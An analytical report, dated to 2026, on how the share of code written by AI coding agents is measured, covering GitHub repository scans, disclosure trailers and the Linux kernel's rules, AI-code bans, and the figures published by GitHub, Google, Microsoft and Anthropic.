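Searching the same projects repeatedly is a better way to measure growth. Robbes and colleagues chose about 130,000 GitHub projects in August 2025 and have searched them several times for agent files, signed commits and marked pull requests. In October 2025 they estimated that 15–19% of the projects showed signs of agent use. The lower estimate rose from 15% to 22% in February 2026 and 26% in early April. Some of the increase may be due to better detection, because the researchers kept adding new agents to their list.

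In *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (2026), Robbes, Matricon and colleagues ran the same searches on 12,794 projects created after 29 August 2025 and found signs of agent use in nearly three quarters of them.

| | Older projects | Projects created after August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent files in the repository | 12% | 48% |
| Any sign of agent use | 26% | 72% |
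| Median AI-assisted share of commits, among adopters | about 10% | about 30% |
| Share of commits that a quarter of adopters exceed | about 25% | about 75% |

The 72% is a share of projects, including any with just one agent file or AI-assisted commit. The last two rows come closer to measuring how much work the agents did. For each project, the researchers divided the AI-assisted commits by all AI-assisted and human commits since the first sign of an agent, excluding ordinary bots and routine changes such as merges. The medians come from their breakdown by programming language. In a typical new project with visible agent commits, agents contributed to nearly a third of the commits. In a quarter of such projects, they contributed to about three quarters or more.

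Khosravani and Mockus found a similar divide in a sample of 100 projects with Copilot's instruction file. One large group had added the file within six days of the first commit. The others were established projects that added it years later. Microsoft's .NET runtime did so after about 24 years.

### What the samples leave out

Both Robbes samples include only projects with at least 10 stars (GitHub's version of a bookmark), 5,000 lines of code and 100 commits, and exclude forks. The older projects also needed a commit in the three months before the researchers chose them. Only about 130,000 of GitHub's hundreds of millions of projects qualified. The rules exclude most coursework, personal experiments and small libraries. A time-zone library, for example, could be too short to qualify even if many programs depended on it.

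The same thresholds may favour projects that use agents in the newer sample. These projects had about seven months to reach 100 commits and 5,000 lines, which is easier with an agent's help. Robbes and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, and their data support it. Among the new projects that barely reached 100 commits, 49% had agent files or had told Git to exclude them, compared with 69% of the most active tenth. The rate is probably lower still among projects below the cut-off. But even 49% is more than three times the rate for the older projects, so the thresholds are unlikely to explain the whole difference.

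The new projects are also an unusual mix. Many of them build tools for AI agents, so their developers have an obvious reason to use agents themselves. One individual created more new repositories with agent traces than Microsoft did. Rust is common among the new adopters and Java is rare. The 72% therefore doesn't predict how much a company that maintains old Java software will use agents.

False matches are a minor problem. Robbes and colleagues checked about 400 flagged commits by hand and found eight clear mistakes, or 2%. They found one among about 400 pull requests. They excluded patterns that were too ambiguous, such as CONVENTIONS.md, a file that Aider recommends but many projects write for human readers.

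Missed agent use is a bigger problem, and the researchers estimate its extent. Of the new projects, 7,680 had agent files or had told Git to exclude them, and 73% of those also had detectable AI-assisted commits. The other 5,114 had no such files, but 1,510 of them had AI-assisted commits. If the commit search also catches 73% of the agent-using projects in this second group, then about 2,060 projects in the group used agents (1,510 ÷ 0.73). Adding these to the 7,680 gives 76% of all the new projects.

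Even 76% may be too low. Among projects that kept all their agent files out of the repository, the published counts imply that only 58% had detectable AI-assisted commits, so developers who hide these files apparently also tend to leave fewer traces in their commits. Replacing 73% with 58% in the calculation raises the estimate to about 80%.

The size of commits also suggests hidden agent use. The median commit without an agent's mark added 10 lines in the older projects and 29 in the new ones, close to the 42 lines of the median marked commit. Robbes and colleagues think it implausible that people suddenly began writing commits three times as large, and suspect that agents wrote many of the unmarked commits in the new projects. But new projects may grow in larger steps than mature ones whoever writes the code, so the evidence is suggestive at best. If the researchers are right, the 30% median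 is too low as well.

### Claude Code's share of all public commits

Several people have tried to estimate an agent's share of everything on GitHub, including the repositories that Robbes and colleagues exclude. The best-known estimate comes from an article for the research firm SemiAnalysis, *Claude Code is the Inflection Point* (O'Laughlin, Eliahou Ontiveros and Nanos, 5 February 2026). *Claude Code is the Inflection Point* reported that Claude Code was authoring 4% of public GitHub commits, and predicted that it would account for more than 20% of daily commits by the end of the year. The article credits GitHub and SemiAnalysis's own analysts for the data.

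Another count supports the 4%. AI Focus' *damn claude, that's a lot of commits* (2026) reports 57.8 million public commits on GitHub in the week of 16 March 2026. Claude Code made 2.6 million of them, or 4.5%, up from 0.7% in the last week of September 2025. All AI coding tools together made roughly 5% of commits in March. A script from Kinlan (2026) can make such a count by querying GitHub's search service for the number of commits that carry an AI co-author trailer or come from an agent's account. It records the totals without downloading the commits.

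A share of 4% or 5% is compatible with a median of 30% in new projects that use agents, because those projects are a small and active group. The smaller figure also covers old projects, automated commits and repositories whose owners have never tried an agent. Both figures exclude agent work that carries no signature.

These search totals reinforce the doubts about World of Code. In one week of March 2026, GitHub's search found about three times as many Claude Code commits as Khosravani and Mockus report for the five months from December. Duplicates might explain some of the gap, but could explain most of it only if they were extraordinarily common. World of Code evidently contains only a small part of the agents' recent public output.

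The March count also leaves most of the growth in public commits unexplained. Weekly commits more than doubled in six months, from 27.7 million to 57.8 million, but signed Claude Code commits accounted for only 8% of the increase. Unsigned agents may have made much of the rest, but so might ordinary bots or new programmers, and a search for signatures cannot distinguish them.

Later figures do not agree well enough to test the 20% prediction. At March's volume, 20% would be about 11.6 million commits a week. LangPop's *The AI coding tool index* estimates 9.4 million commits with Claude's co-author line in July 2026, or about 2.1 million a week, slightly below the March count. Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026) points to much faster growth. By 2 November it had attributed 214.1 million public commits and pull requests to agents, 83% of them, or about 178 million, to Claude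 Code. At LangPop's July rate, Claude Code would have needed 19 months to reach that total. It had been available for only about 20 months, and its rate was far lower in 2025. Either its output rose sharply after July or the two trackers are counting different things. Amplifying warns that its units vary, with Codex measured in pull requests and Replit in automatic commits, one for each prompt.

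## Declared AI help in widely used packages, and the rules for declaring it

Most public repositories have few users besides their owners, so AI's share of all public commits doesn't show how much AI-written code has reached the packages that other software depends on. Two scans of heavily used projects in 2026 counted declared AI help, meaning commits that a person or tool had marked with an AI's name. Both counts are lower bounds because they leave out undeclared help.

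### Two scans of the commit record

In *Who's Writing Open Source Code?*, Stephen O'Grady of RedMonk, a firm that studies software developers, analysed 15 projects, five each with small, medium and large numbers of contributors. He chose projects that many people rely on, and favoured those written in C, an old language common in operating systems, to make the three groups easier to compare. The projects received about 24,000 commits in the first half of 2026. Only dozens of these, fewer than 1%, came from an agent's own account or named an AI tool as co-author. Two projects accounted for 73% of these AI-credited commits, and almost half of the 15 projects had none.

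A wider scan in August 2026 covered 5,682 GitHub repositories containing the code of the most depended-on packages in 16 registries, the services programmers use to install packages by name. In addition to RedMonk's two signals, the scan looked for "Assisted-by" trailers naming an AI tool and for attribution formats specific to some tools. Commits with any of these signals rose from 0.48% of the total in August 2025 to 5.32% in July 2026. Most of the rise came by March, and the share then stayed between 4.58% and 5.32%. The share for the whole year was 2.9%, or 17,279 of 589,798 commits.

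Marked commits were concentrated in a few repositories. Ten held 40.8% of them, and a hundred held 84.9%. Of the 3,533 repositories with any commits during the year, 687, or about a fifth, had at least one marked commit. Another 2,149 repositories had no new commits. The developers of a typical package in this set therefore declared no AI help in the past year, even though the overall share of marked commits rose elevenfold.

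Declared AI help could increase because developers use AI more or because they disclose it more often, and O'Grady thinks his data reflect both. In the wider scan, most of the jump in early 2026 came from one tool. Commits with a Claude Code co-author trailer rose from 97 in December to 2,037 in March, while those with a Cursor trailer rose from 1 to 48. If developers had generally become more open about using AI, the other tools' counts should have risen by similar amounts. Anthropic released two new models in February, so increased use of Claude Code is the more likely explanation.

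The Copilot trailer that Microsoft switched on by default in April can't explain much of the rise. Of Copilot's 4,857 marks in the wider scan, 4,613 are commits by its agent under its own account, which leaves only about 240 for trailers of every other kind.

### Why one scan found under 1% and the other 4%

For the first half of 2026, the wider scan's figure was 4.13%, several times RedMonk's. The gap could come from the choice of projects or the number of signals. To separate the two, the wider scan's author ran the same program on RedMonk's 15 projects, once with RedMonk's two signals and once with all four. The figures below exclude merge commits.

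| Projects | RedMonk's two signals | All four signals |
|---|---|---|
| RedMonk's 15 projects | 0.54% | 1.05% |
| Critical packages | 3.57% | 4.13% |

The extra signals add about half a percentage point to the figure for either group of projects. The two groups differ by about three points with either set of signals, so the choice of projects explains most of the gap.

The extra signals add half a point, but they nearly double the count for RedMonk's projects, from 94 commits to 182. The difference can be much larger for a single project. In go-git, a version of Git written in Go, the four signals mark 269 of 731 commits, and RedMonk's two alone mark only 12.

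RedMonk's sample leans towards older C projects, while many of the top packages in the registries are smaller, newer or run by companies. One company can account for most of a registry's marked commits. NuGet, which serves Microsoft's .NET platform, had a marked share of 6.84%, the highest of any large registry in the scan. Repositories owned by Microsoft and its related projects supplied 95.6% of the marked commits. Without those repositories, the share was 0.88%.

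Both scans count commits that reached a project's main code, which users receive only when the project publishes its next version. The scans cover only new code, and AI's share of all the code in a typical package must be much smaller than its share of new code.

### A million "critical" repositories

AI World's *AI agents are increasingly writing open source software code* (2026) gives a higher figure than the commit scans. Across one million repositories, the share of pull requests with an agent as co-author rose from 2% in October 2025 to 10% in May 2026. Part of the difference arises because it counts pull requests rather than commits, and the two reveal different agents. The article's question is how much AI-written code "actually ships to production", but its 10% appears to include pull requests that maintainers rejected.

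AI World calls all one million repositories critical and says the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body, decided which ones qualify. The examples it names, such as Node.js and npm, are critical, but its list is about 175 times as long as that of the wider scan, which covered the top packages of 16 registries with only about 5,700 repositories. The foundation publishes a score that ranks projects by how critical they are. AI World may have used a very low cut-off on that ranking, but its article doesn't give one.

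AI World's totals also suggest that most of these repositories see little activity. It reports that human-authored contributions rose from around 300,000 to 400,000 within a few months. If those are monthly totals, the average repository received less than one human pull request every two months. The 10% is therefore a better estimate for a broad set of public projects than for the software that many other projects depend on.

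### What the Linux kernel asked developers to declare

All these counts depend on what projects ask contributors to declare. The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most servers and Android phones, is a good example because its developers wrote a detailed rule and then argued about it in public. They email one another changes as patches, which become commits once a maintainer accepts them.

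The rule grew out of a meeting of senior maintainers in late 2025. Sasha Levin, a kernel developer, promised to write down what they had agreed but did not commit to enforcing it, according to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026). Under the resulting document, which shipped with Linux 7.0 in April 2026, anyone who used AI on a patch should add an Assisted-by trailer naming the tool and the model version. The example was "Assisted-by: Claude:claude-3-opus coccinelle sparse", where the last two words name conventional code-analysis programs. According to the kernel's guide to submitting patches, leaving out the trailer "may impede the acceptance of your work".

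Every Linux kernel patch carries a "Signed-off-by" line, with which a person certifies the Developer Certificate of Origin, a statement that they have the right to submit the code under the project's licence. The kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* forbids AI agents from adding this line, because only humans can legally make the certification. The person who submits the patch must review all the AI-generated code, check that it complies with the licence, sign off and take full responsibility.

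In the mailing-list thread *coding-assistants: simplify attribution* (2026), Jonathan Corbet, who maintains the kernel's documentation, recalled two reasons for recording which model a contributor used. The project could find the affected commits if a court ruled that a particular model's output infringed copyright, or if a model turned out to tend to introduce a certain kind of security flaw. Corbet would not guess whether either use would ever matter.

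Christian Brauner, another maintainer, objected that the trailers gave AI companies free advertising. Theodore Ts'o, in a message quoted in Chehab (2026), added that some developers might be using unreleased models whose names were not public. The project shortened the trailer to "Assisted-by: LLM" (large language model). The shorter trailer met both objections but was useless for either of the purposes that Corbet remembered.

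The shorter trailer also covered very different kinds of help, so a count of Assisted-by trailers would not separate them. One developer had used Gemini, Google's model, to review a patch and had quoted the potential problems it flagged in the patch's description, but none of the code came from the model. The developer asked whether the rule should distinguish this from having an AI write new code.

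### Why the kernel dropped the trailer

Compliance was low. In July 2026, Corbet counted 706 tagged commits in the first test version of Linux 7.2, about 5% of the total. For Linux 7.3, Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026) gives 1,884 of 18,533, or about 10%. The article relays a report from LWN, a Linux news site, on the maintainers' meeting in Prague on 8 October 2026. Dave Airlie, who maintains the kernel's graphics code, guessed there that roughly 90% of contributors now use language models. Those contributors may not use a model for every patch, so we can't work out from the two percentages how many patches should have carried the trailer. Still, nobody at the meeting seems to have thought that 10% was close to the true share.

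Maintainers had little means of enforcing the rule. A participant in the July discussion pointed out that people could deny using AI, and that even when a patch looked machine-written there was "no definite proof". Content-based detectors have the same problem with single files. When Corbet proposed the shorter wording, he noted that at least one maintainer was also removing the trailers before accepting patches.

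Some maintainers found the trailer useful. In July, Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the most senior maintainers, opposed a proposal to abolish it because the trailer was already helping with many patches in the parts of the kernel he looks after. He and others wanted to know whether AI had helped with a patch before they reviewed it. Another developer replied that contributors could explain this with more nuance in a cover letter, the email that introduces a set of patches, without cluttering the permanent record.

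The Prague meeting accepted that view in October and agreed to drop the trailer, and Levin posted the change the next day, this time with Kroah-Hartman's support, according to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026). *AI Coding Assistants* no longer mentions the trailer, but its rules on signing off and responsibility are unchanged.

Linux kernel documentation's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* still asks contributors to be open about where their code came from, so the headline of Slashdot's *Linux Maintainers Can Now Submit AI-Generated Code Without Declaring It* (2026) is overstated. The guidelines apply when a tool created "a meaningful amount of content", such as a new function from a chatbot or a file that an assistant drafted and a person tidied up. They exempt spelling fixes, reformatting and simple completion of names.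 They ask contributors to name the tools, describe the prompts, and say which parts the tools affected and how they tested the result.

The change will make AI commits harder to count, because Git stores trailers with the commit, while cover letters normally stay in the mailing list's archive. The guidelines still mention changelogs (the kernel's term for commit messages) as well as cover letters, but the October meeting agreed that the information need not go in changelogs. If the kernel's declared AI share falls in 2027, the new rule will probably be the reason. Researchers tracking AI use in the kernel will have to search the emails.

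Critics think the project has given up too much. Laurent Pinchart, a kernel developer, argued that it still needed to set clear expectations about AI, even if some people ignored them. LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a blog post, argues that when serious defects appear, it will be hard to tell whether an AI introduced them. Nobody could reliably tell before either, because only a tenth of commits had a trailer. But researchers could have checked those commits, a sample of known AI-assisted work, for unusual numbers of faults, and that sample will no longer grow.

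LPAR also argues that nobody will be able to enforce the kernel's licence if human work can't be told apart from AI output, because the US Copyright Office expects applicants to separate the two. That conclusion is too strong, because the guidance LPAR quotes lets people claim copyright in their own contributions, and humans wrote decades of kernel code before these tools existed.

### Projects that ban AI code

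Other projects refuse AI contributions altogether. Gentoo (a version of Linux), NetBSD (another operating system) and QEMU (a program that imitates one kind of computer on another) were among the first. RedMonk's *The Generative AI Policy Landscape in Open Source* listed all three as banning AI code in April 2026. Such policies can change quickly, as the kernel's did twice between April and October.

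A survey by Kate Holterhoff (2026) found 72 formal policies on AI contributions among about 86 organisations. Most permit AI-assisted contributions under conditions that vary widely. The proportion with a policy is surely higher than in open source generally, because Holterhoff began with 32 organisations and added others as readers told her about their policies. Bans were at first most common in operating systems and security-critical software, but by April they had spread to desktop programs such as the image editor GIMP and to games such as OpenTTD. Some projects with strict rules for code make exceptions for documentation and translations.

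Maintainers most often justify their policies by the quality of submissions and the time it takes to review them. A contributor can now produce a long patch in minutes, but checking it still takes a maintainer hours. A ban lets the maintainer close it without a detailed review. Reviewing also helps train newcomers, who may later become maintainers. At the Prague meeting, Thomas Gleixner half-jokingly suggested a "Not-assisted-by" trailer, and Arnd Bergmann said it would help him decide which contributors to spend time on.

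The legal argument concerns the same certificate that kernel developers sign. A model may reproduce code from its training data without naming the source, so a person who submits its output may be unable to say truthfully that they have the right to do so. RedMonk reports that both QEMU and the Linux Foundation, which supports the kernel, treat this as the central legal question. QEMU refuses the code, while the kernel project accepts it if a person signs for it and bears the consequences. The kernel's rule makes clear who is responsible, but it does not help that person find out where the code came from.

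Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and has the final say on the kernel, opposes banning AI tools. He thinks developers should understand what they submit, whatever tools they used. Under the kernel's guidelines, maintainers may reject a patch without detailed review if its author can't explain and defend it, whether or not they can prove that AI was used. But questioning contributors takes time, and some pass the questions on to a chatbot and send back its answers.

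### Whether bans and stigma reduce disclosure

A ban gives contributors who use AI a strong reason to hide it, because declaring it guarantees rejection. Some will stay away, which may be what the project wants, but those who submit anyway will not declare their AI use. A project with a ban and no declared AI commits might therefore contain no AI-written code or a great deal of it. Torvalds made a similar point in January 2026, when he said that documentation would not stop people from sending low-quality AI patches because those people don't label them.

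Contributors have an incentive to hide AI help even when a project allows it. The kernel's guidelines let a maintainer give AI-generated patches extra scrutiny, review them later than human work or reject them outright. Each may be a sensible use of a maintainer's time, but each also discourages contributors from declaring AI help. According to Linux Stans, some kernel contributors kept quiet partly for fear of a backlash, and Torvalds thought that many were ashamed of using the tools. Torvalds, who has less to lose, posted a set of patches in October and said that Claude Code had written the implementation and the tests.

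Hiding the use of AI can also do a project more damage than the AI-generated code does. Tom's Hardware's *Linux lays down the law on AI-generated code* describes a dispute at GZDoom, a project that updates the engine of the video game Doom. Contributors discovered that one of its developers had used AI-generated patches without saying so. He told his critics to make their own copy of the project if they didn't like it, and most contributors did, under the name UZDoom. Tom's Hardware concludes that most developers mind the dishonesty more than the AI. That may be right, but the contributors who left could have objected to both.

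Stigma plausibly reduces disclosure, but the evidence is thin and consists mainly of what kernel developers believe about their colleagues. According to Linuxiac, disclosures were also missing because many contributors didn't know the rule existed. Nobody quoted in the debate had compared disclosure in similar projects with and without a ban, or in one project before and after a ban. The kernel never banned AI, yet about nine in ten of its commits carried no trailer, so lifting a ban elsewhere would probably not be enough to make declarations reliable.

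### Records that tools make themselves

If some developers don't declare AI help because they forget or don't know they should, the tools could declare it for them. Many agents already add a co-author trailer by default. Konstantin Ryabitsev, who works on the kernel's development tools, had his agent also record what it had done, as in "Assisted-by: LLM [design, codegen, tests]". He told the other developers that a short instruction in an AGENTS.md file was enough. This would distinguish an AI that wrote code from one that only reviewed it, but it wouldn't show how much of the code came from the AI, and it would rely on the agent's description of its own work.

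Line-level attribution is more precise. The agent or editor reports each change as it happens, and a separate program tracks which lines came from the AI. When the developer commits, the program saves a list of the AI-written line ranges and can add the model's name and a link to the session. Some tools store this information as a Git note, a piece of text attached to a commit without altering it.

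Suppose an agent writes 40 lines for the time-zone library, and the developer rewrites five of them and pastes in ten more from a chatbot in a web browser. The record would credit the agent with 35 of the 50 lines and the developer with the other 15, because the program detected those as keyboard or clipboard input. AI wrote 45 of the lines, so the record would show an AI share of 70% when the true share was 90%. That is still far more informative than a single trailer.

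| Record | What it would show | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Trailer naming the model | That this model had some part in the commit | How much it wrote, and what else it did |
| Trailer listing tasks | Whether AI designed, wrote or tested the code | Which lines it wrote |
| Cover letter | How the developer used AI, in their own words | Anything the developer leaves out |
| Line-level record | Which lines came from a connected tool | Pasted code, and help with ideas or debugging |

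Line-level records are also easy to lose. Git doesn't copy notes when someone downloads a repository in the usual way. The scan of 5,682 repositories did not fetch them, so it would have missed any project that declared AI help only in notes. A squash merge also loses notes unless a program transfers them to the combined commit, and developers can delete notes or never install the program that writes them. Automatic records would help most with contributors who are willing to declare AI use but forget or don't know how, and would do little about those who have a reason to hide it.

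## The figures GitHub and AI companies publish about themselves

Outside researchers can search only public code, and they can detect AI work there only by its style or markings. GitHub and the AI companies can also see private repositories, editor logs and agent sessions, and they publish much higher figures. On 28 October 2026, GitHub's *Octoverse* (2026), its annual report on site activity, reported that over 40% of September's pull requests began with an agent's draft, up from 17% in March. Also in October, Anthropic told prospective investors that its model Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions in September.

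### What GitHub counted

GitHub found 110 million agent-drafted pull requests in September, about six times as many as in March, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026). GitHub counts a pull request as agent-drafted if it detects that an agent wrote the first draft. Rojas adds in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* (2026) that the figure does not measure lines of code and that GitHub describes detected use as a lower bound.

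The 40% figure is a minimum for the share of pull requests that agents start, which is different from AI's share of code. It counts a pull request in full even if a person later rewrites most of the agent's draft, and it excludes any that a person drafted first, even if an agent did the rest. It also leaves out autocomplete and commits that developers push to a project's main version without a pull request. AI's share of new lines could therefore be higher or lower than 40%. Agents' pull requests are somewhat more likely than others to change several files (87% against 79%), but that doesn't show how many lines they change.

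EconoTimes reports that GitHub's totals generally include private repositories as well as public ones. A comparison with public data suggests that most of the 110 million were private. Amplifying's *Agent Trends* (2026) counts pull requests on public GitHub that carry an agent's mark. It found about 2.1 million from six agents in one week of late October, a rate of roughly 9 million a month, which is less than a tenth of GitHub's figure for September. Some of the gap may also exist because GitHub detects agents that leave no public mark.

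Amplifying's estimate of the agents' share is lower than GitHub's too. In data up to 27 September, 32.5% of the public pull requests in its sample were agent-marked, while GitHub reported over 40% for that month. Private projects may use agents more, which would help explain the gap. But Amplifying's figure had dropped to 21% by 31 October, and it's hard to believe that programmers gave up a third of their agent use in five weeks. A change in the sample or the method seems more likely. Amplifying's *Methodology* warns that its numbers can change as it adds agents and refines its searches. Amplifying keeps the exact queries private, so outsiders can't repeat its count, just as they can't repeat GitHub's.

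GitHub's numbers support its claim that it misses some agent work. If the 110 million pull requests with a detected agent in September were just over 40% of that month's total, the total was just under 275 million. March had a sixth as many with a detected agent, or about 18 million, and if those were 17% of the total, the total was about 108 million. Pull requests with no detected agent therefore rose from about 90 million to about 165 million in six months. New programmers and ordinary bots could account for some of that increase, but people are unlikely to have nearly doubled their own output so quickly. Undetected agents probably drafted a good part of the rest.

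GitHub says activity picked up around June, as models improved, agent tools spread and more agents ran on remote servers. It does not attribute the increase to any one of these.

### How many drafts are merged

Developers merged 1.3 billion pull requests on GitHub in the year to 30 September 2026, an average of about 108 million a month. Activity grew so much during the year that comparing this average with the 275 million opened in September would not give a reliable estimate of the share that projects rejected or ignored.

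Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code* reports that merged pull requests quadrupled in a year. If the monthly number grew at a steady rate, about 190 million of the 1.3 billion merges came in September, equal to roughly 70% of the pull requests opened that month. If most of the growth came after June, both figures would be higher. The estimate depends too much on when the growth happened to serve as a merge rate, and it does not separate agents' drafts from people's.

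Smaller studies do separate them. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* examined 567 pull requests made with Claude Code in 157 open-source projects. Maintainers merged 83.8% of them, compared with 91.0% of a matching set of human ones. These developers had openly said that they used Claude Code when few people did, and they may have been more careful than the average user in September 2026. The result is also weak evidence about private repositories, where the person who merges a pull request may be the one who asked the agent to write it.

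### Google and Microsoft

In June 2024, Google engineers reported on the company's research blog that AI had produced 50% of code characters, and they defined the figure unusually exactly. They divided the characters programmers had accepted from AI suggestions by the sum of those characters and the ones programmers had typed, leaving out pasted text.

Four months later Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told investors that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed and accepted. The two figures must measure different things, because Google's programmers are very unlikely to have halved their use of AI over the summer, but Pichai gave no formula. In April 2025 he raised the figure to well over 30% and described it as code where people had accepted AI suggestions. Interpreted loosely, that description could include all of a long change in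 which someone accepted only one suggested line.

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said the same month that software had written perhaps 20% to 30% of the code in the company's repositories for some projects. Taken literally, the figure covers existing code as well as new code. That would be surprising for a company with decades of old code, so he may have meant only new code. "Software" could also include conventional programs that generate code from templates, which companies used long before language models.

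Google and Microsoft made these statements before coding agents became widespread, so the statements don't show what either company's programmers were doing in late 2026.

### Anthropic's 90%

In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's production codebase, according to iMasters' *Anthropic admite* (2026), which summarises a company report. The share had been in single digits when Anthropic released Claude Code in February 2025. In the October filing it made to prepare for selling shares to the public, Anthropic put Claude's share at over 90% for September. But the filing refers to "contributions", and Montoro (2026) notes in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* that Anthropic doesn't define the term. Some of the rise since May could therefore come from a change in what the company counted.

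The filing also reports that each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. This is hard to reconcile with Claude writing 90% of the code. The remaining 10% would be more than four times what an engineer and their tools together produced per day in 2024, and engineers who now spend much of their time directing Claude would have to be writing it by hand.

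Claude's share would have to be about 98% for handwritten output to stay level. "Over 90%" could mean 98%, but a company with that share would probably have published the higher figure. More likely, the two figures use different units, such as commits for the share and lines for the volume, or the remaining 10% includes pasted and automatically generated code that nobody typed.

News reports have made both figures sound stronger. TecStudio's *Claude já escreve 90% do código da Anthropic com produtividade 45x maior* (2026) presents a 45-fold increase in code as a 45-fold increase in productivity. An engineer who lets an agent write 900 lines where 200 would do produces more code but may do a worse job. The Europa Press headline *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026) can be read as describing all of Anthropic's code, but the figure covers one month's contributions.

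At Anthropic, though, the gap between stock and flow may be shrinking. At 45 times the 2024 rate, an engineer adds as much code in three months as in 11 years at the old rate. Unless the company deletes most of that code, it may already have more machine-written code than its engineers wrote before 2025. Very few companies can have changed this quickly, so Anthropic's share is a poor guide to other companies' shares.

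Anthropic has also tried to measure Claude's share of the work, not just of the code. ABC Color's *Claude ya realiza el 26 % del trabajo para crear nuevos modelos* (2026) reports that in September Anthropic estimated Claude was carrying out 26% of the tasks involved in developing new models, up from almost none in February. People still supervised the work, and the estimate has the weakness of relying on ratings by Anthropic's own models. One would expect a large gap between this figure and Claude's share of the code, because developing a model also involves choosing experiments and interpreting results, and an agent can write every line of a program after a person has made all the important decisions about it.

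### One change, counted five ways

A company can measure the percentage of code written by AI by counting the characters programmers accept in the editor, counting the lines in merged changes, or asking its developers. Even the first two methods can give very different results for the same work.

Suppose a developer adds a feature to the time-zone library. She types 100 lines and accepts 100 more from an AI tool in her editor, then deletes 60 of the accepted lines because they don't work. She pastes in another 100 lines from a chatbot in her web browser. Finally, she runs a conventional, non-AI program that turns official time-zone data into a 200-line table. The merged change has 440 lines: 100 typed, 40 from the editor's AI tool, 100 from the chatbot and 200 in the table. For simplicity, all the lines are equally long.

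| Method | Calculation | AI share |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted characters over accepted and typed characters | 100 ÷ 200 | 50% |
| Merged lines known to come from the editor's AI tool | 40 ÷ 440 | 9% |
| The same, without the generated table | 40 ÷ 240 | 17% |
| Adding the chatbot's lines, still without the table | 140 ÷ 240 | 58% |
| The whole change, because AI helped with it | 440 ÷ 440 | 100% |

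The 50% uses Google's 2024 formula. It includes the 60 lines that she deleted, because she had accepted them first. If the formula counted only the accepted lines that survived, it would give 40 out of 140, or 29%. The formula also leaves out the chatbot's 100 lines, because she pasted them. The first error raises the figure and the second lowers it, so the result is fairly close to the 58% that best describes the code she and the AI tools wrote, but only because of the numbers in this example.

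The generated table matters most when a company counts lines. Neither a person nor a language model wrote it, but including it lowers the measured AI share from 17% to 9%. If an agent had run the program that generated the table, a company might credit all 200 lines to the agent. Large companies have many generated files, so how they count these files could easily change a published figure by more than a year's growth in AI use would.

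Agents also make the accepted-character method obsolete. An agent edits files directly, so there may be no suggestion to accept, and the programmer may type almost nothing. A company that kept the method would miss most of the agent's work, but if it switched to another, it could no longer compare its figures with those from earlier years.

### What developers report

DX, a company that measures the productivity of software teams, asked developers how much of their merged code they believed AI had written. *AI-generated merged code holds steady at ~30%* (Reock, 2026) reports an average of 27.4% across more than 500 organisations in the first quarter of 2026, up from 22% in the previous quarter. Among developers who used AI tools every day, the average rose from 24.1% to 30.8%.

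Reock had expected a bigger rise because much better models had come out in late 2025. He suggests that most teams had not yet changed their habits to make use of the new models. The larger increase among daily users fits that explanation. But "steady" is an odd word for the result, since the reported share grew by about a quarter in three months.

DX's figure averages developers' percentages, so it can differ from AI's share of the code when some developers merge far more than others. On a team of ten, nine developers might each merge 100 lines, 20% written by AI, while the tenth uses agents heavily and merges 2,000 lines, 90% written by AI. The average of the ten percentages would be 27%, but AI would have written 1,980 of the team's 2,900 lines, or 68%. Agents make it easy to produce a lot of code, so the developers with the highest AI shares may well merge the most. A survey average near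 30% is therefore compatible with AI writing a much larger share of the code.

The answers may be too low or too high. A developer may forget dozens of small autocompletions, or think of a function as her own because she corrected the AI's draft. Someone who worries that colleagues look down on AI use may give a low number. But people also tend to remember when an agent built a whole feature and forget the routine edits they made by hand. They may count AI code they later threw away, and staff whose employer pays for AI tools and encourages their use have a reason to overstate the figure.

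DX plans to compare the survey with an automatic measure from its clients' version-control records. If that measure can recognise pasted code, the comparison would show whether developers guess too high or too low. The survey figure is close to the 29% that a classifier estimated for American Python code at the end of 2024, but this does not confirm either figure, because the two cover different people, periods and units.

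### Whether to trust the companies' figures

The best argument for the companies' figures is that nobody else has the records. A code editor can log each suggestion a programmer accepts, and a company that runs an agent can log every edit the agent makes. If most agent-drafted pull requests are in private repositories, a search of public GitHub will miss most of them.

The increase in activity is also clearly real. Tom's Hardware reports that GitHub told customers and engineers it had added 4 million processor cores and 160 petabytes of storage during the year to handle it, and a company doesn't add that much equipment just for publicity. But Tom's Hardware goes too far in presenting GitHub's activity totals as exact figures supporting the idea that AI now writes most code. The totals measure how much activity GitHub handled, not who wrote the code.

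The main objection to these figures is that the companies publishing them sell AI tools and also decide what to count. Constantin (2026) reports in *GitHub Universe* that GitHub launched a new Copilot system on the day it released *Octoverse*, and began letting large customers use every Copilot feature and pay for the AI they use. GitHub earns more if customers come to see agents as the normal way to work. Anthropic has even more at stake. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the filing to mean that the company's core plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. A high share of AI-written code is evidence that the plan is working.

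A change in definition can greatly alter the totals, even when nobody intends to mislead. *What 986 million code pushes say about the developer workflow in 2025* (Williams, 2025), written for GitHub, discusses a year with 986 million pushes, the uploads that send new commits to the site. *Octoverse* counts 17.9 billion for 2026. Together the two figures suggest eighteenfold growth, but that is badly wrong because they use different definitions. When GitHub recalculated the earlier years under its new definition, it found that 2026 exceeded 2024 and 2025 combined.

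Anthropic's figure is more dependable than a chief executive's remark on stage, because investors can sue over false statements in a prospectus. However, the cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard notice that no regulator has judged the document's accuracy, and a claim about undefined "contributions" would be hard to prove false.

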